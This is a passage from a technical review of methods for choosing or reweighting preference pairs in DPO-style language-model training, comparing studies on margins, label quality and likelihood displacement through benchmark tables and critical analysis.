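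Training on the middle range of pairs beats training on the full dataset by 8 to 12 points and using the reward model's filter by 2 to 6. Zhang and colleagues tuned the limits of the middle range, which gives it some advantage over the full dataset. Their summary reports gains of 11% to 18%, but these are relative increases in the win rate, averaged over four benchmarks. The summary lists a 15% gain for Qwen, but the gain calculated from their results is about 11%.

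The gain does not come from extra information in the validation set. Adding the validation pairs to the full training set did not consistently improve results, and Llama's AlpacaEval win rate fell to 73.2%. Reversing 40% of the validation labels lowered Llama's result when trained on selected pairs from 87.1% to 80.4%, still slightly above its result with the full dataset. On the smallest model, selecting pairs by exact influence gave 86.2%, about the same as selecting them by the two stand-ins for it.

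In the larger models, most of the gain came from the loss difference. Trimming both extremes by implicit margin alone, with 80% of the pairs kept, gave 77.3% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen, no better than training on all the pairs. For the three Pythia models, the same kind of trimming gained 5 to 9 points. A mid-range implicit margin is therefore not a reliable sign of a good pair by itself.

The pairs the method dropped were weak training data, but not all of them were harmful. Training on them alone gave scores of 61.2% for Llama and 58.3% for Qwen, below the full dataset's scores but above the 50% that marks no improvement.

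### A pair that helps one model can harm another

Zhang and colleagues conclude more broadly that the quality of a preference pair depends on the model as well as the data. The same pair can help one model and harm another, because the weight $\sigma(-m)$, the pair's gradient and the validation direction in the formula all depend on the current parameters. Changing the model can therefore change the size of the pair's influence and even its sign.

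In the addition problem from the Argilla data, for example, the chosen response gives only the equation, with the correct sum, while the rejected one introduces a wrong sum with a short sentence. A model that can almost add numbers of this size may learn something about arithmetic. A weaker model can't tell which sum is right, so it can only learn to leave out the introduction. That lesson would be harmful wherever users want an explanation, even though the label is correct.

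The experiments support the idea that a pair's usefulness depends on the model, but they don't show that the same pair can help one model and harm another. Zhang and colleagues found that the sets selected for two models overlapped more when both models were from the Pythia family than when they came from different families. Filtering by GPT-4's rating margins improved Llama's results on AlpacaEval but not Qwen's. On Vicuna-Bench, another set of prompts, the same filter lowered Qwen's win rate from 62.1% to 52.2%, though with only 80 questions, chance could explain much of that drop. Zhang and colleagues did not train one model on the pairs selected for another, which would test the idea directly.

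In Selective DPO, however, models of different sizes and from different developers learned the 300 held-out pairs in similar orders, and pairs that were easy for a small Qwen model were usually easy for a larger one. This and the earlier finding can both hold if models largely agree on which pairs are harder but differ in how many of the hard ones they can use. A developer could then reuse another model's ranking with a small loss in performance, as in the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model's ranking, but would still have to choose the cut-off for the model in training.

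## Keeping the pairs on which a model's own margin is small

Selective DPO discards the pairs with the highest validation loss, which are those with the lowest implicit margins. Qi and colleagues use a similar ranking but keep the pairs with the lowest margins. They report that a tenth of a dataset chosen this way trains better models than a random tenth, and often better models than the whole dataset.

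### The lowest tenth of four datasets

The selector model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that other researchers had aligned with several rounds of DPO. Qi and colleagues compute each pair's implicit margin from this model and its pre-DPO checkpoint, then keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. They train two other models on these pairs. One is a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, which they test on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which they train with DPO and test on AlpacaEval 2.

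The baselines include random selection, Selective DPO and ZIP, which keeps text that is hard to compress. Each cell gives RewardBench accuracy and then the length-controlled win rate after DPO, in per cent:

| Dataset | Lowest margins, 10% | Random 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | ZIP, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 70.6 / 17.9 | 68.8 / 16.6 | 69.2 / 16.6 | 70.1 / 17.2 | 70.1 / 17.8 |
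| Skywork (77,000) | 75.9 / 20.6 | 71.9 / 19.6 | 73.1 / 17.5 | 72.8 / 18.7 | 78.1 / 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 73.3 / 18.4 | 70.2 / 17.5 | 71.9 / 16.7 | 72.9 / 17.8 | 73.9 / 18.4 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 75.2 / 19.9 | 73.9 / 18.6 | 75.2 / 18.1 | 76.1 / 18.3 | 75.6 / 18.7 |

The lowest tenth beat the random tenth in all eight comparisons. It led by 1.3 to 4.0 points for reward models and by about 1 point for DPO. A win rate near 18% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so no single DPO result is convincing, but all four favor the lowest tenth.

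The comparison with the full dataset is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Qi and colleagues say their reward models beat those trained on all the data in over 67.5% of cases. They report four RewardBench category scores and an overall score for each of four datasets, and the subset is ahead in 11 of these 20 comparisons (55%). On the overall score it is ahead only for SHP. The subset does better with DPO, where it leads in seven of eight comparisons, although one lead is only 0.08 points. Training on a random tenth of the data also gave a higher raw win rate than training on all of it for three of the four datasets, so beating the full dataset is not strong evidence of good selection.

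On RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons, reward models trained on the selected pairs beat those trained on random pairs by 2 to 14 points. But on reasoning, they did worse than models trained on random pairs for three of the four datasets, and worse than models trained on the full dataset for all four. With RLHFlow, reasoning accuracy was 69.9% for the selected pairs, 75.6% for random ones and 77.2% for the full dataset.

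### Ties or contradictions?

The method ranks pairs by signed margin, so the lowest tenth may contain no near-ties. If the selector contradicts more than 10% of a dataset's labels, every selected pair has a negative margin. Wang and colleagues' reward models far exceeded that share, with negative average margins on a quarter of HH-RLHF even after training on those labels. Qi and colleagues do not report how many of their selected pairs have negative margins, and they do not test a rule based on absolute margins.

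The DPO gradient weight keeps rising as the margin falls below zero, so their argument that it peaks at zero does not settle the question either. The corrected argument would favour pairs that the model ranks opposite to the label over ties. It would also apply to the wrong model, because the selector is not trained further, and the model that is trained starts with the same weight on every pair.

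Two of the paper's additional results suggest that the selection consists largely of contradictions. The first comes from varying the share of SHP that the reward model trains on, lowest margins first:

| Share kept | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 62.8% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the best share is 10% to 15%. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the drop at 5%, because that subset still has about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback subset that reached 73.3%. Pairs with very low margins are often mislabeled, which would explain why training on the bottom 5% gives a poor model and why adding the next 5% helps so much. Training on the band from 5% to 15% alone would test this.

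Response length also suggests that the rule may not be selecting near-ties. The implicit margin adds up log-ratios over all the words in a response, so long responses tend to have margins far from zero, whether positive or negative. A rule that selected near-ties should therefore favour short responses, but responses in the selected Skywork pairs are about 7% longer than the dataset's average. Length explains only part of the benefit. The longest tenth of Skywork gave an accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for random pairs and 75.9% for the lowest margins.

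If the selection does consist mostly of contradictions, its success is hard to reconcile with other experiments. When Deng and colleagues trained on the UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins, the results were far worse than with random pairs. Their 2,000 pairs were the lowest 3% of the dataset rather than the lowest 10%, which may explain part of the difference. The selectors also differed. Theirs had trained on a sample of the same dataset, so a negative margin meant that a label disagreed with the rest of the data. For a selector aligned on other data, a negative margin may only mean that the dataset rewards something the selector does not, and the pair could still be correctly labeled and worth learning from.

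This explanation has limits. Two other selectors, one from the Gemma family and one from the Tülu family, chose Skywork pairs that worked almost as well, with accuracies of 74.9% and 75.0%, so an explanation based on the selector's tastes would require all three to share them. The method also beat random selection on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), by 70.5% to 68.0%, although Wang and colleagues had found that the lowest tenth of that data by score margin trained a reward model less accurate than chance. Deng and colleagues found that a pair's implicit and score margins are only weakly correlated, so the lowest tenth by each measure may contain quite different pairs. The code is public, so another team could count the negative margins and compare the signed rule with an absolute one.

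These results are evidence that a low signed margin under a separate model can identify useful pairs. The experiments never isolate near-ties, so they do not show whether near-ties are useful.

### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

When the pairs have no labels yet, selection by margin has to use the absolute margin. In 2024, Yang and colleagues studied this case for iterative DPO, in which a model repeatedly answers new prompts, receives labels for its answers and trains on them.

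They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The model then generated eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. From the 28 possible pairs per prompt, the researchers picked the pair with the smallest implicit margin, the pair with the largest, or the first two responses. A reward model called PairRM labelled the chosen pairs in place of human annotators. A second set of experiments took one random pair per prompt and ranked the pairs across the whole collection.

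In both sets, training on the pairs with the smallest margins gave the best models and training on those with the largest gave the worst, with random selection in between. When the researchers ranked pairs across the collection, training on the 15,000 with the smallest margins worked better than training on all 20,000, so adding the 5,000 with the largest margins did harm. When they added pairs in the opposite order, starting with the largest margins, performance rose sharply with the last 5,000, which had the smallest margins.

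The model's uncertainty explains little of this. Yang and colleagues checked how often the implicit margin predicted PairRM's label. For the pairs chosen within each prompt, it was right 55% of the time on the smallest margins and 63% on the largest, so the model could hardly predict the labels even where its margins were largest. The variance of the label, $p(1-p)$, is therefore 0.247 for the smallest margins and 0.233 for the largest, a difference of only 6%.

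A large margin in this design also means that the model strongly favours one response, which is different from a clear gap in quality. PairRM's label went against the model in 37% of these pairs. At an absolute margin of 2, for example, a pair gets a DPO weight of 0.12 if the model agrees with the label and 0.88 if it disagrees. The pairs on which it disagrees would then supply about four fifths of the total weight at the start of training. The poor results for large margins therefore cannot simply mean that the model had nothing left to learn from those pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to pairs on which it is confident. Unusually long responses are another possible cause, since the margins were summed over words.

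A small margin here is also different from a tie. PairRM ranks the two responses independently of the model being trained, so its label gives the model a preference to learn even when the model has none. In terms of the earlier theory, the model has not settled on an answer for many of these pairs, but one is available. Human annotators might have found some of these pairs much harder to judge.

The advantage of small margins persisted over several rounds of training. Selecting the smallest-margin pairs in every round kept improving the model, while random selection brought little or no gain after the first rounds. With a fixed total budget, collecting more labels in early rounds worked better than collecting more in later ones. Because PairRM both supplied the labels and judged the results, GPT-4 served as a second judge to check that the model was not merely learning PairRM's quirks.

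In 2024, Muldrew and colleagues proposed a related method called active preference learning. Huang and colleagues group it with the work of Yang and colleagues, as methods that use the implicit margin to decide which data to prioritize. Song's 2026 survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes it as reducing uncertainty about preferences by maximizing information gain. Maximizing information gain is not the same as picking the smallest margins, because when a pair is a known tie, its label is unpredictable but the model learns nothing from it.

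Later methods have developed both halves of this idea. Song's survey lists MAPLE (2025), which selects comparisons with a Bayesian model of what is still unknown, and UPO, which discards samples on which a reward model is uncertain. The two treat uncertainty in opposite ways because they use it at different stages. It is a reason to ask a reliable annotator before a pair is labelled, but a reason to doubt the label once a reward model has supplied it.

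### A wide score margin with a small implicit margin

A small implicit margin does not show whether there is anything to learn, and a wide score margin does not show whether the model has already learned it. Huang and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call alignment potential. With $\Delta_r$ for the score margin and $\Delta_\theta$ for the model's own margin, it is

$$M_{AP} = |\Delta_r| - |\Delta_\theta|$$

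The score margin estimates how far apart the two responses should be, and the model's own margin measures how far apart they are now. Pairs with the largest difference between the two margins get priority.

The researchers compute the model's own margin using the reward from SimPO, a preference-training method without a reference model. A response's reward is $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token. They use this instead of DPO's implicit margin, which is zero for every pair before training. A small margin then means that the untrained model assigns the two responses about the same average log-probability per token. Apart from the factor $\beta$ and the absolute value, this is the reference margin that Kim and colleagues also try to keep small in their Balign method.

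Four pairs illustrate the measure. The first comes from the researchers' data, and the other three are invented. In the first, the prompt asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same. The chosen response answers "0 (False)" and explains why, and the rejected one answers "1".

| Pair | Score margin | Model's margin | Difference | Difference with the model's margin counted 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
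| Tabasco question | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 | −8.85 |
| Clear winner that the model cannot yet tell apart | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Near-tie on both measures | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.35 |
| Near-tie in score, but the model strongly favours one response | 0.5 | 4.0 | −3.5 | −9.5 |

Ranking by the combined measure selects the pair in which one answer is clearly better but the model has not yet learned the difference. Score margin alone would put the Tabasco question first, although the model already separates its two answers well. Ranking by the smallest model margin would instead favor the near-tie, from which the model would learn little.

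The two margins have different units, so Huang and colleagues divide each by its standard deviation. They then multiply the model's margin by a weight $\alpha$, which they choose from five values between 0.25 and 5. The last column assumes that both margins have the same spread. Setting $\alpha = 2.5$ would move the near-tie ahead of the Tabasco question. The best weight was 0.5 in one experiment, 2.5 in several, and 5 in another. Under the theory, the two margins should be equal once training is complete, but this does not determine $\alpha$. Huang and colleagues list the need to tune it as a limitation.

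### How much faster the largest errors can teach

Huang and colleagues also prove that training on the pairs furthest from their target can be more than twice as fast as training on random pairs. In the proof, each response has its own adjustable score, and its error is its current score minus its true reward. Training is complete when all the errors for a prompt are equal. With the best step size, training on a pair replaces both errors with their average.

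Suppose four responses have errors of 3, 1, −1 and −3, with a variance of 5. Training on the pair with errors 3 and −3 sets both to zero and cuts the variance to 0.5. Training on one of the six pairs at random leaves an average variance of 3.3. In a simulation with ten responses, random selection needed about six times as many steps as selecting the pair with the largest discrepancy.

The proof assumes more favourable conditions than real training. It uses the true rewards and exact preference probabilities instead of single labels, and training on one response leaves the others unchanged. It also gives the highest priority to pairs that the model orders strongly the wrong way, whereas $M_{AP}$, the measure used in the experiments, ranks many of these pairs lower because, with an imperfect reward model, the disagreement may mean that the label is wrong. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's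 labels more often on the pairs with the highest $M_{AP}$ than on those with the largest signed difference, so this precaution removes some errors.

### What the combined measure achieved

In their main test, Huang and colleagues used responses that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it wrote to UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from the ArmoRM reward model. They kept 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, and trained with SimPO. Compared with a random 40%, selection by $M_{AP}$ raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended questions, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by a wide score margin alone or a small model margin alone also helped, but less. The combined measure also did best in tests with DPO and with labels from PairRM.

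A larger experiment had the models write new prompts. Each model trained on pairs from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts plus 10,000 additional pairs. The additional pairs came either from more UltraFeedback prompts or from rewritten prompts, filtered by score margin or by $M_{AP}$. The table shows length-controlled win rates, in per cent:

| Additional pairs | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
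|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 28.5 | 54.0 | 56.9 |
| More UltraFeedback prompts | 42.7 | 35.8 | 62.6 | 66.4 |
| Rewritten, widest score margins | 40.0 | 41.1 | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Rewritten, highest $M_{AP}$ | 42.8 | 43.8 | 63.9 | 66.9 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because both filters draw on the same kind of pool. Taking the model's margin into account added nearly 3 points for Llama and less than 1 for Gemma, where chance could easily explain the difference. Most of the improvement came from having more data.

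These experiments support small model margins better than those of Qi and colleagues do, because the absolute value keeps strong contradictions from being counted as near-ties. But they support them only when the score margin is wide, since a pair that is close on both measures ranks low at any moderate value of $\alpha$.

### Hardest first, with new labels

DOTA, a framework for cheaper iterative training, gives contradictions the highest priority. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), measure a pair's difficulty by what they call preference perplexity:

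$$\text{PFP} = \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

This team is different from the two others led by a Zhang. The value is positive when the model assigns the rejected response a higher likelihood than the chosen one. DOTA favours the highest values, so it ranks pairs by signed difficulty from hardest to easiest, with pairs whose responses are equally likely in the middle. Unlike the implicit margin, this measure doesn't use a reference model.

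The researchers justify keeping high-PFP pairs by saying that they produce larger gradients, but their derivation does not establish this. They refresh the reference model so often that every pair keeps a DPO weight close to one half, so pairs differ only in the gradient of the log-ratio. But a function's value does not determine the size of its gradient, so a high PFP can go with a small gradient. PFP also depends on length, so a high value can simply mean that the chosen response is longer. If the tokens in both responses have an average log-probability of −1, a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200 give a PFP of 100, even though the model finds both equally likely per token.

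The experiments are stronger than the derivation. In each of three rounds, the model answered prompts from HH-RLHF, and a Skywork reward model labelled the new answers. The table compares ways of choosing 30% of the pairs. SeRA keeps those with the largest implicit margins, and BeeS, from Deng and colleagues, keeps those with a wide margin on both the implicit and the outside score. Each cell gives the average score on nine benchmarks with fixed answers, such as mathematics and coding, and then on four sets of open-ended questions:

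| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 39.3 / 57.2 | 49.4 / 69.2 | 42.9 / 69.2 |
| SeRA, 30% | 39.6 / 58.3 | 50.0 / 69.7 | 43.4 / 70.4 |
| BeeS, 30% | 41.6 / 60.0 | 51.5 / 71.7 | 44.8 / 71.0 |
| Highest PFP, 30% | 42.7 / 61.8 | 52.8 / 73.0 | 45.8 / 73.3 |
| All pairs | 42.4 / 62.0 | 52.9 / 72.7 | 45.8 / 73.7 |

Training on the hardest 30% of pairs worked about as well as training on the full set and beat BeeS by 1 to 2 points, averaged over three runs. BeeS clearly beat random selection, so both clear-gap pairs and difficult pairs were useful. A pair can be both, because the reward model may score one answer much higher while the model in training still assigns a higher probability to the worse answer.

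The advantage remained with less accurate labels. With an older, weaker reward model, the average open-ended score over the three models fell by about 1.8 points for the hardest pairs, 2.0 for BeeS and 1.7 for random selection. If the wrong labels had been mostly among the hardest pairs, the score for those pairs should have fallen more than the other two.

A version of DOTA that needs less computation does not generate answers to every prompt. It groups similar prompts into clusters and samples mostly from those with a high average PFP, but occasionally from rarely sampled ones. For Llama, this version scored 42.8 on the fixed-answer benchmarks with less than a third of the computation required to use all the pairs. Because it selects prompts rather than individual pairs, the version in the table is a better test of the measure.

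### Why keeping and dropping hard pairs can both work

Selective DPO and the truncated influence method improved models by dropping the pairs that these methods favour, or some of them. The studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| Method | Pairs it keeps | Who computes the margin | Labels | Share kept | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Lowest signed implicit margins | A separate aligned model | Inherited | 10% | RewardBench, AlpacaEval 2 |
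| Yang and colleagues | Smallest absolute implicit margins | The model in training | New, from a reward model | 1 of 28 pairs per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 |
| Huang and colleagues | Wide score margin, small model margin | A reward model and the model in training | From the same reward model | 40% | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
| DOTA | Rejected response likelier than chosen | The model in training, each round | New, from a reward model | 30% | Fixed-answer and open-ended questions |
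| Selective DPO | Lowest validation loss | Models trained on the other half of the data | Inherited | 50% | AlpacaEval 2 |
| Truncated influence | Middle range of two measures | The model in training, or a copy of it | Inherited | 52–64% | AlpacaEval prompts |

Whether small-margin pairs help or harm training corresponds most closely to the source of their labels. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and the DOTA team, a reward model labels responses that the model in training has usually just written. These labels can be wrong, but they follow one consistent standard, so a label that conflicts with the model's own ranking often reveals a mistake the model can correct. In an existing dataset, the conflict may instead come from a careless annotator. For example, the lowest-margin pairs in HH-RLHF, with their original labels, did severe damage in the experiments of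 Wang and colleagues and of Deng and colleagues. DOTA used HH-RLHF's prompts with new answers and labels, and its hardest pairs did almost as well as the full set.

A model may also learn more easily from its own responses, because it can already produce the chosen one, whereas an inherited pair may require knowledge the model lacks or arithmetic it can't do. This would fit Selective DPO's explanation that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. The experiments change the responses and the labels together, so they don't show which matters more.

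The share of data kept also affects the comparison. Qi and colleagues used Selective DPO to select only 10% of each dataset, and it never beat random selection on length-controlled win rate. Its developers keep half of UltraFeedback. The easiest tenth may consist mostly of pairs that a model learns very quickly, while the easiest half also includes harder pairs with correct labels. The version Qi and colleagues tested may also differ from the original, since they describe it as favouring low reward-model uncertainty, which is not part of the original ranking.

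Both rules can hurt performance on reasoning tasks. Selective DPO halved Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics, and reward models trained on Qi and colleagues' lowest-margin pairs did worse on reasoning. But with new labels, DOTA's hardest pairs raised Llama's score on the same mathematics test to 49.2%, compared with 44.2% for random pairs.

One experiment could test whether the pairs that Selective DPO drops from UltraFeedback do harm because of bad labels or because of the model's limited capacity. A team could have several reliable judges relabel the same responses, then train on both versions. If the new labels made the pairs useful, the old labels were the problem. If the pairs still did harm, the model probably lacked the capacity to learn from them.

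## Keeping small-margin pairs but changing the loss

Small-margin pairs may be poor training data because they contain little information, or because DPO makes poor use of the information they contain. Filtering experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because dropping a pair removes both its texts and the comparison between them. Several teams have kept the pairs and changed the loss, usually to reduce a side effect of DPO that is worst when the two responses are alike.

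### How DPO can make both responses less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and that of the rejected response by 10. The difference grows by 6, so the loss falls, even though the model is now 55 times less likely to write the chosen response. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

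*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm contributes to the problem by amplifying changes in the rejected response's probability. Raising a chosen response's probability from 50% to 100% adds only 0.69 to the difference, while cutting a rejected response's probability from 1% to 0.01% adds 4.6. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found severe displacement in a significant portion of chosen responses after one pass over the training data. The paper's altered loss reduced this displacement.

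Razin and colleagues trace displacement to how a model represents tokens (words and word pieces). The model turns the text so far into a vector $h$ and scores each possible next token by the dot product of $h$ with that token's vector $W$. If each response is a single token, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$. Every token whose vector points in that direction gets a higher score, including tokens outside the pair.

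An invented example with one-dimensional vectors shows the effect. Place "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ by $-1-(-2) = 1$, towards "Yes":

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 85% | 68% |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 10% | 3% |
| Yes | +1 | 5% | 29% |

The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 8.5 to 23, as intended, but both tokens lose probability, all of it to "Yes". Training also changes the token vectors, which helps the chosen token, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

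Razin and colleagues observed this in real models that had to agree or disagree with a statement. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained the model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 96% to 27%, but much of the lost probability went to the same word with a space in front.

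### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers trained models with DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of this score. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, but rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

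The paper's main experiment used unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each, and a judge model labelled a refusal as better than an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, although it should have raised it. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

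In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the other's, and the probability moved to answers that complied. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the damage and raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that rewards the chosen response's own probability also prevented the damage, but raised refusal rates less.

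This experiment shows that running DPO on pairs of similar responses can do harm, but it is weak evidence that those pairs contained a useful signal. Comparing two refusals gives no information about whether to refuse, and picking the winners at random gave similar results.

### Similar representations and close scores

A pair with a high CHES score need not have a small score margin, just as responses with similar wording can differ widely in quality. Pang and colleagues argue that small-margin pairs do badly because of displacement, but some of their own results weaken the argument. Using a separate embedding model, they found that UltraFeedback pairs with smaller rating margins tended to have responses that were further apart. They call this counterintuitive and suspect the embedding model is the cause. Dropping the pairs with the highest CHES scores lowered the length-controlled win rate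 of Llama-3-8B after DPO, from 9.4% on all the pairs to 8.1% without the top tenth and 6.2% without the top half. Three altered losses designed to counter displacement gave win rates between 4.3% and 4.6%.

Poorly chosen settings may explain some of these low scores. But the results also fit Razin and colleagues' remark that displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction data, where DPO usually improves models. Displacement has been proven to harm refusals, but it is only a possible explanation for the poor results of near-ties in UltraFeedback.

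### Imitating the better answer of the closest pairs

Pang and colleagues first tested whether close pairs are worse under the ordinary loss. They divided UltraFeedback into three parts by rating margin, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Both the raw and the length-controlled win rates fell as the margins shrank, and the training loss fell more slowly on the closer pairs. At the team's usual batch size of 128, one pass over 5,000 pairs is only about 39 updates, and clear-gap pairs have an advantage in so short a run because they move the model further per update. The closer samples probably also contained more wrong labels.

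They then devised MixDPO, which trains on the pairs in order from the widest rating margin to the narrowest. Pairs with a margin of at least 0.5 get the DPO loss. The remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset, get the loss used in ordinary fine-tuning on example answers:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response $y_w$. Minimizing this loss makes each token of the response more likely given the ones before it. The loss doesn't use the rejected response, so these pairs can't cause displacement.

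The table gives win rates in per cent, with the length-controlled rate first and the raw rate second for AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73 / 10.19 | 3.9 | 2.39 / 1.24 | 3.0 |
| DPO | 9.37 / 16.77 | 20.4 | 5.14 / 4.72 | 10.0 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 / 36.65 | 16.6 | 7.67 / 6.71 | 10.2 |

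On Llama, MixDPO's length-controlled win rate was 5 points higher than DPO's, and its raw win rate was more than double. Much of the raw gain may come from sorting the pairs, because Selective DPO, which also trains from easy to hard, reached 30.4% in the same comparison. In a separate test, MixDPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than a version that sorted the pairs and dropped those with the smallest margins, so the imitation stage also helped.

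Two results count against MixDPO. On Arena-Hard, Llama scored 3.8 points lower with MixDPO than with DPO. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 also depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut Llama's length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, below plain DPO. At 1.5, where half the dataset gets the imitation loss, that rate fell to 3.8%, about where the model started, and the raw win rate dropped to 2.6%. If small-margin pairs were generally good to imitate, a moderate increase in the threshold should not have lowered the win rate so much.

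### Was it the comparison or the text?

Pang and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs contain valuable signals. Their result would support this more strongly if the comparison had contributed to the gain. The imitation loss uses the comparison only to choose which of two responses to imitate, and in many of these pairs the "chosen" response is rated no higher than the other. In another experiment, the researchers drew 4,000 UltraFeedback pairs with identically rated responses. All such pairs fall below the threshold of 0.5, so ties make up more than half of the 7,387 pairs below it.

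There is also evidence against the alternative explanation, that the chosen texts were simply good examples. When the researchers used the imitation loss on every chosen response in UltraFeedback, without DPO, both models had length-controlled win rates below 3%. Imitating the rejected responses too gave similarly poor results.

A little imitation at the end of training may work differently, by correcting habits the model picked up during DPO. Pang and colleagues say this stage counters overlong answers. If so, more imitation would also undo DPO's benefits, which fits the collapse at higher thresholds.

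A further test complicates this explanation. The researchers swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth, so that the closest pairs got the DPO loss and the next-closest got the imitation loss. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. They present this as robustness to errors in the ratings, since the result is comparable with other methods, but the swap eliminated the entire gain over DPO. If any brief imitation stage were enough, the next-closest pairs should have worked about as well. However, the swap also meant that training ended with DPO on the closest pairs, which may have caused the drop instead.

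Experiments that keep the pairs and change the loss can separate these explanations. Filtering cannot, because it has only two settings, in or out. A full set of runs would treat the closest pairs in five ways:

| Treatment of the closest pairs | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Drop them | Nothing |
| Imitate one of the two responses, picked at random | The text |
| Imitate the chosen response | The text and the label |
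| DPO with random labels | The contrast between the texts |
| DPO with the real labels | The contrast and the label |

Comparing the second and third rows would show how much the label adds to imitation, and comparing the last two would show how much it adds to DPO. If the label helped with imitation but not with DPO, the problem would be the loss. If it helped with neither, the pairs would lack a usable preference, even if their text was good.

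Pang and colleagues did something close to the fourth run. They trained models with DPO on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings, in which both responses were good or both were poor. Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to between 2.7% and 2.9%, but Mistral's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with the good pairs and 3.3% with the poor ones. Because the ratings were tied, a gain of 1 or 2 points for a weak model doesn't prove that it learned a preference between the responses.

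### Testing random changes instead of following the gradient

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep the comparison and replace the gradient. (This is not the team that trained image models.) They set aside pairs whose two responses have nearly equal log-probabilities under the reference model, within 3 of each other, and train with DPO on the rest. Their method, ComPO, then processes the pairs set aside:

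1. Make a small random change to the model's output layer.
2. Check whether the change raises the probability of the chosen response and also lowers that of the rejected one. If it does both, the change is a success.
3. Repeat this 1,600 times or more, then move the output layer towards the successful changes and away from the others. If too few succeed, skip the update.

A change that lowers both probabilities counts as a failure, so the method discourages displacement directly.

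The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Training | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B instruct | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.7 | 24.1 | 4.1 | 32.6 |
| DPO without the close pairs | 9.4 | 23.9 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| The same, then ComPO on 100 close pairs | 11.7 | 26.2 | 5.4 | 35.8 |

Dropping the close pairs made almost no difference under the ordinary DPO loss. ComPO then added 1 to 3 points using only 100 of them. This suggests that DPO had missed something in these pairs, but the gains are less secure than they appear. The 26.2% for Mistral's instruction-tuned version is the best of five runs, which averaged 25.0%, less than a point above DPO. The same model's Arena-Hard score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. In a version with more random changes per pair, tripling the number of pairs raised the average only from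 25.9% to 26.3%.

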